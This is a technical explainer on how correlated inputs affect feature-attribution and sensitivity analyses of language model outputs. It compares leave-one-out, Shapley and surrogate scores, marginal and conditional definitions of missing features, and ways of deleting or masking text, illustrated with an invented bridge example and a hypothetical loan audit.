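# Reliability of feature-sensitivity analyses for language model outputs when inputs are correlated

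## What a sensitivity analysis measures and what correlated inputs are

Sensitivity analysis studies how a system's output changes when its inputs change. Engineers and climate scientists use it on simulations too complicated to understand from their equations alone. To apply it to a language model, an analyst alters part of the prompt, runs the model again, and scores that part by how much the output changed. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) illustrates its use in auditing with a request for legal advice. It is appropriate for the advice to depend heavily on the alleged crime, but any dependence on the person's name should be investigated.

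Sensitivity scores are easy to interpret when the parts of a prompt are unrelated. In real prompts, the parts usually overlap, so the same score can mean several things.

A small example shows most of the difficulty. A user asks when the (invented) Kelder Bridge opened, and a search tool adds three passages to the prompt:

- Passage A: "The Kelder Bridge opened to traffic in 1931."
- Passage B: "Traffic first crossed the Kelder Bridge in 1931."
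- Passage C: "The Kelder Bridge carries two lanes and a footpath."

The model answers, "It opened in 1931." The task is to give each passage a number for its contribution to that answer.

### From a prompt to a number

The passages are the units, or features, which are the parts of the input that the analyst chooses to score. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) call them sources in *ContextCite*, a widely used attribution method, and allow them to be anything from a single word to a whole document. The question stays in place throughout because the analyst doesn't need a score for it.

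Next comes the output quantity. A black-box method uses only what goes into the model and what comes out, but "what comes out" has two versions. Some interfaces return only text. Others also return log-probabilities: the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token, a token being a word or piece of a word. With log-probabilities there is a natural choice of value function:

v(S) = log p(original answer | question, passages in S)

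So v({A, B, C}) describes the full prompt and v(∅) describes the question alone. The analyst keeps the original answer fixed and computes how likely the model would have been to write it under a different prompt. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei et al., 2024) uses this quantity averaged over the answer's tokens.

With text alone, the analyst has to let the model write a new answer and measure how similar it is to the old one. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) compares weighted word counts of the two answers. This takes little computation but is crude, because "It opened in 1913" shares most of its words with "It opened in 1931", while a correct paraphrase may share few. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared several better similarity measures and found that BERTScore, which matches words by their meaning in context, came closest to reproducing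 log-probability scores. The log-probability scores still clearly differed from all the others, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend using log probabilities wherever they are available.

The big commercial models often don't return log-probabilities. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's forum, the developer J_Kvt asked why they had disappeared and was told that the 3.X models no longer return them. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a documentation page for using Claude through OpenAI's software library, lists the field as always empty. Microsoft's documentation lists log-probabilities as unsupported for the OpenAI reasoning models it hosts. Without them, as the blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* points out, an analyst who sees only the most likely token will miss every change too small to replace it with another.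 Text-only answers also vary by chance from run to run, so Rauba and colleagues compare samples of answers rather than single ones.

### Three scores from the same runs

The simplest score removes one unit and keeps the rest. Writing N for the set of all units, the leave-one-out score of unit i is

LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N∖{i})

The output's sensitivity to passage A is the drop in log-probability when A is removed and B and C remain. B still gives the date, so the drop will probably be tiny.

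The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, asks instead what A adds on average if the passages arrive one at a time in random order. With n units,

φ(i) = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S∪{i}) − v(S) )

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units in S come before i. The scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), the total effect of including the passages, which makes the method popular for dividing credit. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies it to retrieved documents, one output token at a time. Because n units have 2ⁿ subsets, scoring more than a handful of them requires sampling.

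A third approach fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complicated one. Flip a coin for each unit to decide whether it stays. Run the model on what remains, record the probability of the original answer, and repeat with fresh coin flips. Then fit a linear formula

predicted output = b + w(A)·z(A) + w(B)·z(B) + w(C)·z(C)

where z(A) is 1 if A was present and 0 if it was not. The weight w(A) is A's score. ContextCite works this way, with two refinements. It converts probabilities to the logit scale, log(p/(1−p)), because probabilities stop at 0 and 1 and straight lines don't. And it uses LASSO, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero, on the grounds that an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example 32 altered prompts were enough for a context of 98 sentences. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same recipe to individual tokens.

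All three scores average the change in output when A is added to some set of other passages, but they weight the sets differently. The weights for the bridge prompt are as follows (the last column assumes many coin flips and no LASSO penalty).

| Passages already present when A joins | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Coin-flip surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| B | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
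| C | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| B and C | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

If A had the same effect whatever else was in the prompt, the columns would all match and the choice of method would affect only the amount of computation. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes ContextCite as an approximation to leave-one-out scores, which is right only under that condition. When passages overlap, the ranking depends on the details of each method. Despite its name, TokenSHAP's printed algorithm is closer to the last column than to the Shapley column, because it subtracts the average similarity without a token from the average similarity with it. The surrogate in Monteiro Paes and colleagues alters only a few units at a time, so its weight falls near the bottom row.

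### Kinds of dependence

Inputs are correlated, or dependent, when knowing one helps you predict another. A single prompt is fixed, so correlation has to be defined over a population of similar prompts. Among prompts about bridges, for example, if one passage gives 1931 as the opening date, another passage on the same bridge probably does too.

Repeated passages, such as A and B, are the clearest case. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) lists sources of repetition in practice, including restated instructions, retrieved documents with similar content, and earlier turns of a conversation. This is usually called redundancy, meaning that either unit alone is enough.

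Words also predict their neighbours. If "traffic" were deleted from "opened to traffic in 1931", most readers could restore it, or something close. This dependence gets stronger as units get smaller. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored words instead of sentences, their surrogate predicted the effects of deletions less accurately. They suggest that one reason may be stronger dependence between words, and another that an answer may rely on more words than sentences.

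Attributes are correlated across texts. Formal texts tend to have long sentences and legal vocabulary. First names are correlated with gender, age and nationality, so in the legal-advice example a high score for the name may measure the effect of something the model infers from it.

The remaining two kinds involve something outside the list of units. One is overlap with training knowledge. If the question were about the Sydney Harbour Bridge instead of the Kelder Bridge, the model could very likely give the opening year (1932) without any passage. Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn that a passage can then fully support the answer and still get a low score. The fact is, in effect, also stored in the model's weights, so editing the prompt can't remove it.

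The other is generated text that depends on earlier text. A model writes one token at a time, and everything it has written becomes input for the next token. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", based on a context that contains the birth year. Their method scores the second sentence while holding the first fixed. Because the first sentence already supplies the year, the method may give the context no credit for the age, even though the age came indirectly from the context.

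### Dependence is about texts, interaction about the model

It is easy to confuse dependence with interaction. Dependence is a fact about texts, and one could measure it by counting words in a library without running a language model at all. Interaction is a fact about the model's response: the effect of one unit depends on which others are present. For A and B, with the passages in S as background, the interaction is

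v(S∪{A, B}) − v(S∪{A}) − v(S∪{B}) + v(S)

Zero means that the two effects add. A negative number means that the pair does less than the sum of its parts, as with redundant passages. A positive number means that the units are complementary and produce the output only together. Sign conventions vary, and *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) uses a related quantity that is positive for redundancy. The terms "dependence" and "interaction" are also easy to confuse. For example, *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) defines interactions as "the contextual dependence between features that jointly impact predictions".

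Dependence and interaction can occur separately. Suppose a model grows more confident by the same amount each time it reads the date. Then A and B are heavily dependent but do not interact. Now suppose the question is where the bridge's architect was born, and one passage names the architect while another is a biography that never mentions the bridge. The two passages may have no tendency to appear together in a collection of texts, yet the answer needs both. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) mentions a similar case in question answering, where a good model matches words in the question to words in the paragraph, and each match depends on both words together.

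The effects of interaction and dependence can even cancel out. In *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024) study a somewhat different setting, how well features predict some quantity across a whole dataset. Their v(S) is the amount of variation in that quantity that the features in S explain. For house prices, longitude and latitude predict little separately but together give the location (interaction), while distance to the ocean is useful alone but can be worked out from the other two (dependence).

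In their clearest example, Y = X₁ + X₂ + c·X₁X₂, where X₁ and X₂ are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation β. In the first dataset, c and β are both zero, so there is no interaction or dependence. In the second, c = √6 and β = 0.5, so both are present. Yet in both datasets, X₁ and X₂ each explain half the variance of Y on their own and all of it together, so knowing v for every subset of features is not enough to tell the datasets apart. In their decomposition of the second dataset, the total variance is 10.5, the interaction adds 2.7 to what the features explain jointly, and the dependence subtracts 2.7.

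A deletion-based v(S) for one prompt does not average over other texts, so correlations in the population do not affect it, and the four-term formula above measures only interaction. If the analyst instead fills the gaps with text that is likely given the rest of the prompt, those correlations do affect v(S), and the formula no longer measures only interaction.

### What random switching does and does not fix

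Correlated variables usually cause trouble because they move together in the data, so a regression can't separate their effects. An analyst of a language model can avoid this particular problem by creating the data. If a separate coin flip decides whether to include each passage, passage A appears without passage B as often as with it, so their correlation in the experiment is zero by design. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use this lack of correlation to explain why they need so few runs. The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of relevant sources but only with the logarithm of the total.

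This is a real advantage, and it does solve the regression problem. The trouble moves to two other places.

One problem is that a procedure that ignores the correlations in natural text will produce altered texts that are not natural. This problem is mild when the inputs are whole passages, because a prompt containing only passages B and C looks ordinary. It is severe when the inputs are words, because the model almost never meets a random half of a sentence's words. Its response to such off-distribution input may be a poor guide to its response to normal prompts. Even when the altered text reads well, removing an input can change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give an example of three sentences: John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "He" sometimes travels to San Francisco. Without the second sentence, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie. The score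 for the Charlie sentence then combines the effect of losing one fact with the effect of adding a false one.

The other place is the response, where either A or B is still enough for the answer even though they no longer move together in the experiment. So v is low with neither, high with one, and hardly higher with both. This is a negative interaction, and a linear surrogate has no term for it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their linear assumption to fail when many sources contain the same information, because only removing every copy would then affect the response. With coin flips, two copies disappear together in a quarter of the altered prompts, but five do so in only one of 32, so an analysis with 32 runs would include about one such prompt. The analysis returns weights whether or not the linear assumption holds. To test the assumption, Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest holding out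 a few altered prompts and checking whether the scores predict the output on them.

### What the user wants to know

How much this matters depends on what the analysis is meant to answer. People use these analyses to ask at least four different questions, often without distinguishing them.

The first question is what the model responds to, that is, how its output changes across a range of altered prompts. Deletion scores measure this directly for the alterations the analyst tried. A different question is what information the model had. In the bridge example, A and B contain the date and C does not, which anyone can see without running the model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds the sources that caused it.

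Another question is which edits would change the answer. Removing A alone would probably not change it, but removing A and B together probably would. Leave-one-out scores measure only the effects of single removals, so near-zero scores for A and B don't mean that a reader can delete both without changing the answer.

The hardest question is which source the model used. Suppose one model takes the date from A and another takes it from B, but each would use the other passage if its first were missing. Both models could produce identical values of v for every subset, so no score calculated from v could distinguish them. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested a related case, in which the model could use either the passages or its memory. They replaced a fact in all the retrieved passages with a false value and asked again. Repeating the false value showed that the model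 had relied on the passages, while keeping the original showed that it had relied on memory. On one 7-billion-parameter model, ContextCite's scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.507, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Abbas and colleagues conclude that deletion "answers a different question". When other passages or memory can supply the same value, the drop is small whichever source the model used.

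One could apply their method to A and B by changing the date in B to 1934 and leaving A unchanged. The result would show which passage the model follows when the two disagree. But the passages agreed in the original prompt, and the model may behave quite differently when they agree.

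## Two definitions of a missing feature: marginal and conditional

Most models can't run on part of an input, so v(S) is undefined until the analyst chooses what replaces the absent units. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a film's rating from its genre, duration and cast. Computing its prediction from the genre alone requires some assumption about the duration and cast.

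A language model accepts text of any length, so an analyst can delete a passage from the input. This amounts to replacing the passage with an empty string, which is one choice of replacement among several. The other choices are easiest to understand for models that take a fixed list of numbers, and most of the debate has been about such models.

### The two formulas

Write x for the input to be explained, x_S for its values on the features in S, and X_rest for random values of the absent features. E means the average over those random values. The marginal value function is

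v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

and the conditional value function is

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S ]

An analyst computes the marginal version by copying the absent features from a random row of the data into the input, running the model, and averaging the outputs over many rows. The conditional version works the same way but uses only rows that match the input on every feature in S. Exact matches are often rare, so in practice the analyst has to estimate what such rows would look like.

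Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational". The two agree when the features are independent. When the features are dependent, both versions still give v(N) = f(x) for the full input and the model's average prediction for v(∅). The Shapley values therefore add up to the same total under either definition, and differ only in how they divide that total among the features.

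### The smallest example

Suppose a model takes two features and returns the first, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so the average prediction is 0. Their correlation ρ is 0.9. The input to explain is x₁ = x₂ = 1, for which the model predicts 1.

| Features present | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.9 |
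| both | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. When x₂ is present and x₁ is absent, the marginal version fills in x₁ from its overall distribution, which averages 0. The conditional version fills it in from the values x₁ takes when x₂ = 1, which average ρ × 1 = 0.9.

With two features, a Shapley value is the average of what the feature adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second. The marginal values are

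φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1

φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

and the conditional values are

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.9) = 0.55 = 1 − ρ/2

φ₂ = ½(0.9 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.45 = ρ/2

So the conditional version gives 45% of the credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, derives the general formula for linear models with two features. Under this formula, if x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the conditional scores are −0.45 for x₁ and 0.45 for x₂, even though the prediction is exactly average and there is nothing to explain.

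The false credit comes entirely from the case where x₂ is added first. Leave-one-out scores never include that case, so the conditional leave-one-out score of x₂ is correctly 1 − 1 = 0. But the score of x₁ falls from 1 under the marginal definition to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 under the conditional one, even though x₁ is the only feature the model uses.

Under one of the rules that define the Shapley value, a player who contributes nothing gets nothing. The score of 0.45 doesn't break this rule because, as Rozenfeld points out, the rule applies to v and not to f. Adding x₂ to an empty set raises the conditional v from 0 to 0.9.

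### Inputs that never occur

Marginal replacement, by contrast, can create inputs that rarely or never occur in real data. In the example, when x₁ = 1, real values of x₂ cluster around 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.44. Marginal replacement draws x₂ without regard to x₁, so it picks a value below −1 about 16% of the time. Fewer than one in 100,000 real cases with x₁ = 1 would have a value that low. Some combinations are impossible. In Rozenfeld's example, a model's inputs include age and possession of a driver's licence, and marginal replacement can produce licensed drivers under 16.

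This does no harm when f = x₁, because the model ignores x₂. A simpler version of the example from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, shows when it matters. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two always have the same value. The table gives Shapley values at x₁ = x₂ = 1 for the paper's model and two variations on it. All three models give identical outputs on every input that can occur.

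| Model | Marginal φ₁, φ₂ | Conditional φ₁, φ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| returns x₁ | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| returns x₂ | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| returns x₁, plus 10 if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 | 3, −2.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The conditional scores depend only on how the model behaves on real inputs, so they are the same for all of these models. The marginal scores correctly distinguish the first model from the second, but computing them requires running the models on inputs where x₁ and x₂ differ, which never occur in the data. In the third row, this produces scores of 3 and −2.5 for a prediction only 0.5 above average, because of a quirk in the model that would never affect a prediction on real inputs.

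A hand-written model is unlikely to have a quirk like this, but a neural network may well have many, because training does little to control its behavior far from the training data.

### The dispute

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, the best-known family of Shapley methods for explaining predictions, in 2017. They defined v(S) conditionally, but the conditional version is hard to compute, so their software used the marginal version as an approximation. This mismatch between theory and software started the argument, and in 2019 different groups responded by either improving the approximation or changing the definition.

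Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, improved the approximation of conditional Shapley values. They simulated data from known distributions so they could compute these values almost exactly, then measured each method's error. With three normally distributed features and a linear model, the marginal method, Kernel SHAP, did well when the features were independent, but every conditional method was more accurate once the correlation exceeded 0.05.

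In a harder test, with ten features that had a skewed, heavy-tailed distribution, Kernel SHAP had a mean error of 1.182 and the best conditional method had one of 0.199. When up to three features are present, that method weights the training examples by how closely they resemble the input. When more are present, it assumes a normal distribution. TreeSHAP, a variant for decision trees that is supposed to account for some of the dependence, had almost the same error as Kernel SHAP, at 1.181.

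The choice of definition can reverse a conclusion. Aas and colleagues also explained a model that predicts mortgage defaults from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. For one customer, the same group of features raised the predicted risk the most under the conditional method and lowered it the most under Kernel SHAP.

The strongest argument for the conditional definition is that the marginal one tests the model on unrealistic inputs. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, note that combining one input's present features with another input's values for the absent features generally produces something far from the data. If nobody will ever use the model on such inputs, it is hard to see why its behaviour on them should count towards an explanation of a real prediction.

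Janzing and colleagues changed the definition by distinguishing a feature of the world from the number entered into the model. An applicant's real age and driving licence are related, but typing a different number into the age field doesn't change the licence field. The inputs cause the output, whatever the causal relations between the real features. Finding the effect of setting one input therefore means leaving the other inputs with their usual distribution, which gives the marginal formula. On this view, the SHAP software was already correct, and the attempts to improve it were making it worse.

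Rozenfeld also argues that the conditional approach is unsound because it implicitly treats a correlation as causation in both directions at once. If x₁ caused x₂, x₁ should get credit first, and the scores in the normal example would be 1 and 0. If x₂ caused x₁, they would be 0.1 and 0.9. The averages are 0.55 and 0.45, which are exactly the conditional Shapley values. This criticism seems right when the scores are read as causal effects. It has less force against someone who only wants to know how much an observer can learn about the prediction from each feature.

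As Janzing and colleagues acknowledge, Sundararajan and Najmi had already shown that conditional values can credit irrelevant features. Their 2019 paper was mainly about another option, replacing each absent feature with a fixed baseline value. Deleting text is an example, because the same empty string replaces every missing passage. Sundararajan and Najmi also objected to averaging over any distribution. If f = x₁ + x₂ and both inputs equal 2, the features can get different scores just because their averages differ, even though both affect the output in the same way. Janzing and colleagues don't regard this as a problem because, in their view, the score is meant to explain a departure from the average, so the feature further from its own average should get more credit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy, counts four different "Shapley values" in Sundararajan and Najmi's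 paper.

Janzing and colleagues ran experiments on linear models and found the marginal method more accurate. They took the correct score of a feature to be its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, which for a linear model is the marginal Shapley value. Aas and colleagues measured error as the distance from conditional values. Each set of experiments shows that one definition is a poor estimate of the other when features are correlated, but neither shows which definition to use.

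Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the application. Marginal values are "true to the model" and conditional values are "true to the data". *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) illustrates the distinction with two cases. Marginal values suit a loan applicant who wants to know which inputs directly raise the chance of approval. A researcher studying gene expression in patients with a blood cancer wants to learn about the disease rather than the model. Conditional values are more useful here, because a gene that the model ignores may still be biologically important if it is correlated with one that the model uses.

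The loan case matters legally in the United States because lenders there must tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision, as *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (2023) explains. It would be strange to name a factor that was not an input to the model.

The table of three models supports Chen and colleagues, because no score can both separate a model that returns x₁ from one that returns x₂ and ignore behaviour on inputs that never occur. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise that sets inputs directly, as the marginal definition does, but evaluates the model only on inputs that resemble real data. This would remove the absurd scores in the third row, but it would also make the first two models impossible to tell apart.

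In practice, the choice often depends on the software. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) find that almost all popular packages compute only marginal values. Their own package, *shapr*, estimates conditional values in two ways. It can generate plausible values for the absent features and average the model's outputs, or it can train a second model to predict the first model's output from the present features alone. The second method doesn't need to generate missing values, but it needs a regression that works for every subset of features.

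### The same problem in global sensitivity analysis

Engineers ran into this problem independently. They often want to know which inputs matter across all the conditions a simulation might face, rather than for one prediction. Their standard tools are Sobol indices, which divide up the output's variance. An input's first-order index is the share of the variance it explains on its own. Its total index is the share that remains unexplained when every other input is known.

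Sobol indices assume independent inputs. Under that assumption, an input's total index is at least as large as its first-order index, because it also includes interactions. When inputs are correlated, the total index can be smaller. In the example with f = x₁ and a correlation of 0.9, the first-order indices are 1 for x₁ and 0.81 for x₂, which add up to 181% of the variance. The total indices are only 0.19 and 0, even though x₁ explains all of the variance on its own.

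Song, Nelson and Staum (2016) and Owen and Prieur (2017) studied Shapley effects as a solution for dependent inputs. These are Shapley values in which v(S) is the variance that the inputs in S explain together:

v(S) = Var( E[ f(X) | X_S ] )

In the example, v is 1 for x₁, 0.81 for x₂ and 1 for both. The Shapley effects are therefore ½(1) + ½(0.19) = 0.595 for x₁ and ½(0.81) + ½(0) = 0.405 for x₂. They add up to 1, which removes the double counting. But x₂ still gets about 40% of the credit, even though the model doesn't use it, because the definition is conditional.

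Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, take a different route to the same kind of answer. Their method first converts the correlated features into independent ones, then scores the independent features, and finally passes the scores back to the originals. For the conversion they use optimal transport, a technique for turning one distribution into another while moving the data as little as possible. In the two-feature example it produces independent variables Z₁ and Z₂ such that

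x₁ = 0.847·Z₁ + 0.531·Z₂

x₂ = 0.531·Z₁ + 0.847·Z₂

The output is x₁, so Z₁ accounts for 0.847² = 0.718 of its variance and Z₂ for 0.531² = 0.282. The same squared weights divide each score's share of the variance between the two features. So x₁ gets 0.718 × 0.718 + 0.282 × 0.282 = 0.595, and x₂ gets the remaining 0.405. In this case the method matches the Shapley effects exactly, without evaluating subsets of features.

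Du and colleagues designed their score to show where predictive information is, including information that several features share. They tested it on simulated data in which the outcome was 5X₁ plus noise and X₁ had a correlation of 0.8 with a second feature. Leaving out X₁ and refitting the model gave X₁ a reduced score, because the second feature could partly replace it. In theory, this score falls from 25 to 9. Their method still gave X₁ at least 16, and also gave the second feature some credit. They warn that a high score doesn't mean a feature is indispensable.

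The result also depends on the conversion. Du and colleagues give an example in which two features are exact copies, one independent variable represents both, and each copy gets full credit. With the conversion used above, each feature's share would approach half as the correlation approaches 1. Du and colleagues accept this dependence and recommend reporting the settings. They mention language models as a possible application, since words are strongly dependent, but they tested the method on simulations and an HIV dataset. The method also scores features across a population, so it can't yet show which passage mattered for one answer.

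### Missing text

Both definitions are harder to apply to text. Suppose an analyst removes one word from passage A in the bridge example, leaving "The Kelder Bridge opened to ___ in 1931." The conditional distribution assigns each possible word a probability based on the rest of the sentence. "Traffic" and "pedestrians" would be likely, and most words would have almost no chance. The marginal distribution is based only on how common each word is overall, so sampling from it would often produce something like "opened to of in 1931".

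An analyst can't estimate the conditional distribution of text by looking for matching rows, because most sentences occur only once. Even with tables of numbers, Aas and colleagues found that their matching method worked well only when matching on about three features or fewer. For text, the analyst would normally use a language model to write the fillers, and any mistaken assumptions in that model then affect the scores.

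Marginal replacement is less destructive with whole passages, because replacing passage A with a random passage from another prompt at least leaves the text grammatical. Conditional replacement, however, can restore the information that the analyst meant to remove. Passage B also gives the opening date, so a plausible replacement for A will often say 1931 as well. Passage C might even get some credit for the date. If bridges with two lanes and a footpath tend to date from around 1930, replacements written to go with C will include the right year slightly more often than replacements written with no context.

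The choice matters most when the analyst is looking for discrimination. In a hypothetical example, a bank uses a language model to review loan applications. Half of the applicants have names that suggest a particular ethnic group, and 90% of them live in a district called Northside, compared with 10% of the other applicants. The model ignores names, but it rejects 30% of applications from Northside and 10% of the rest.

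For an applicant from Northside with one of those names, the rejection probability is 10 percentage points above the average of 20%. Under the marginal definition, the address gets all 10 points and the name gets 0. Under the conditional definition, knowing only the name raises the expected rejection probability to 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 10% = 28%. The name therefore gets ½(8) + ½(0) = 4 points, and the address gets the other 6.

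Now suppose a second model has the same rejection rates but bases them on the name and ignores the address. The scores for the name are as follows.

| What the model uses | Marginal score of the name | Conditional score of the name |
|---|---|---|
| address only | 0 points | 4 points |
| name only | 10 points | 6 points |

An auditor who asks whether the model reacts to the name needs the marginal score, which gives a clear answer in both cases. The conditional scores of 4 and 6 are close, and would be identical if names predicted addresses perfectly. But the marginal score of 0 would mislead an auditor who asks whether people with these names get worse results, because the first model rejects 28% of them and 12% of everyone else. The conditional score reflects this difference, although comparing the two rejection rates would show it more directly.

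Real applications contain many other clues to ethnicity, such as languages spoken or place of birth. Swapping only the name can produce an applicant whose details don't fit together, and the model may react to the mismatch. Choosing a name that fits the remaining details avoids this, but the new name will usually suggest the same ethnic group as the old one, so the test may hardly change the attribute it is supposed to test.

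Conditional scores also depend on who else is applying. In a city where names and addresses were unrelated, the name's conditional score under the first model would be 0 instead of 4, even with the same model and application. An auditor who reports a conditional score therefore has to state the population it refers to, and a filler model trained on general web text may not represent the bank's applicants.

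## Deleting, masking and rewriting parts of a prompt

To score one word, an analyst has to send the model a prompt without it, and can write that prompt in several ways. In a simpler version of the bridge example, the prompt contains only passage A, "The Kelder Bridge opened to traffic in 1931", so that repetition doesn't interfere, and the user still asks when the bridge opened. The analyst scores "opened", which matters because many other things could have happened to the bridge in 1931.

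### Five ways to remove a word

| Method | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Deletion | The Kelder Bridge to traffic in 1931. |
| Mask or neutral token | The Kelder Bridge [MASK] to traffic in 1931. |
| Nearest-neighbour word | The Kelder Bridge closed to traffic in 1931. |
| Sample from a language model | The Kelder Bridge reopened to traffic in 1931. |
| Fluent rewrite | The Kelder Bridge was carrying traffic in 1931. |

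Deletion is the simplest method and needs no second model, but here it leaves a sentence without a verb. It also moves later tokens forward and may change how the remaining text is split into tokens. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*, warn that changing the number or position of tokens can directly affect the scores, independently of the missing word's meaning. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids this by leaving the text in place and blocking the model's attention to the chosen token, which requires access to the model's internals.

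A mask shows where text was removed, but it is neutral only if the model has learned to treat it as a gap. BERT, a 2018 model used in many of the experiments below, learned to guess words hidden behind a [MASK] token. Most current language models write from left to right and had no such training. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) nevertheless uses mask tokens in prompts for these models, on the grounds that this introduces no off-distribution artifacts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Its diffusion model learned from masked text that a mask means "no information at this position", but left-to-right models have no such trained baseline. A chat model may treat "[MASK]" as a redaction or a fill-in-the-blank exercise.

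The nearest-neighbour method replaces a word with one whose embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, is close to the original's. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar embeddings, so opposites are often neighbours. Replacing "opened" with "closed" produces a grammatical sentence that says the reverse, and the score then includes the effect of a false statement. Amara and colleagues describe a version that accepts any word within a maximum distance, and note that the choice of distance is subjective.

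In practice, the conditional replacement described in the previous section means sampling replacements from a language model. ReAgent, one of the methods that *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) covers, scores each token this way. It swaps in plausible alternatives and measures the change in, for example, the probability of the next token. The risk is that the most plausible replacement for a word such as "opened" may be the same word, in which case the swap changes nothing.

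A fluent rewrite usually reads best but is the hardest to control. The rewrite in the table removes "opened" and also changes "to traffic" to "carrying traffic". If the answer changes, either edit could be the cause.

### When the output moves because the text is broken

Suppose the model gives the answer "1931" a probability of 0.95 with the original sentence, 0.55 after deletion and 0.70 with the fluent rewrite. (These numbers are invented.) In natural logarithms, the deletion score is

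log 0.95 − log 0.55 = 0.55

The rewrite also omits the opening, but it is a normal sentence, and its score is only log 0.95 − log 0.70 = 0.31. One could therefore attribute 0.31 of the deletion score to lost information and the other 0.24 to lost grammar. This split depends on the choice of rewrite and can't be calculated from the deletion score alone.

*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that gave the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token, which carries no meaning, lowered this to 0.890, a drop of 2.5 in the base-2 logarithm of the odds, the scale the paper uses. Kim, Yi and colleagues argue that neural networks tend to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs, so this kind of erasure overestimates the contribution of unimportant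 words.

Statisticians call this problem extrapolation. A common way to score a feature in tabular data is to shuffle its column and measure how much worse the model's predictions get, which is marginal replacement applied to a whole dataset. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019, later extended with Zhou) gives the example of a model whose inputs include pregnancy and gender. Shuffling pregnancy status tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

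In one simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features had the same weight, and two of those five had a correlation of 0.9. When each feature's importance was measured by shuffling its values, random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the three others with equal weight, and often above a feature with a 20% larger weight. Linear regression gave the correct ranking under the same shuffling, so the error needs both correlated features and a flexible model. In a simpler test, the outcome depended only on x₁. A random forest's predictions depended little on x₂ where it had data, but they varied with x₂ in the empty regions that shuffling reaches.

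*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) repeated the ten-feature test with restrictions on the shuffling. The scores were close to the correct values for linear models and neural networks but varied more for random forests. Language models are very flexible, and a sentence with random words missing is the textual equivalent of an input from a region with no data.

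Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared removal methods for text directly. They trained BERT and a close relative, RoBERTa, with ten random seeds each, on SNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another) and SST-2 (judging whether a line from a film review is positive). They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and recorded how far accuracy fell. They removed the same tokens with every method, so any difference in the drop had to come from the method.

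Blocking attention and inserting mask tokens lowered accuracy the least. With RoBERTa on SST-2, deletion lowered it by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention did. Averaging over plausible fillers produces the most natural text but, surprisingly, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. However, accuracy is an imperfect measure of how natural a text is, because a fluent filler can introduce new content that changes the right answer, which lowers accuracy even if the model processes the sentence well.

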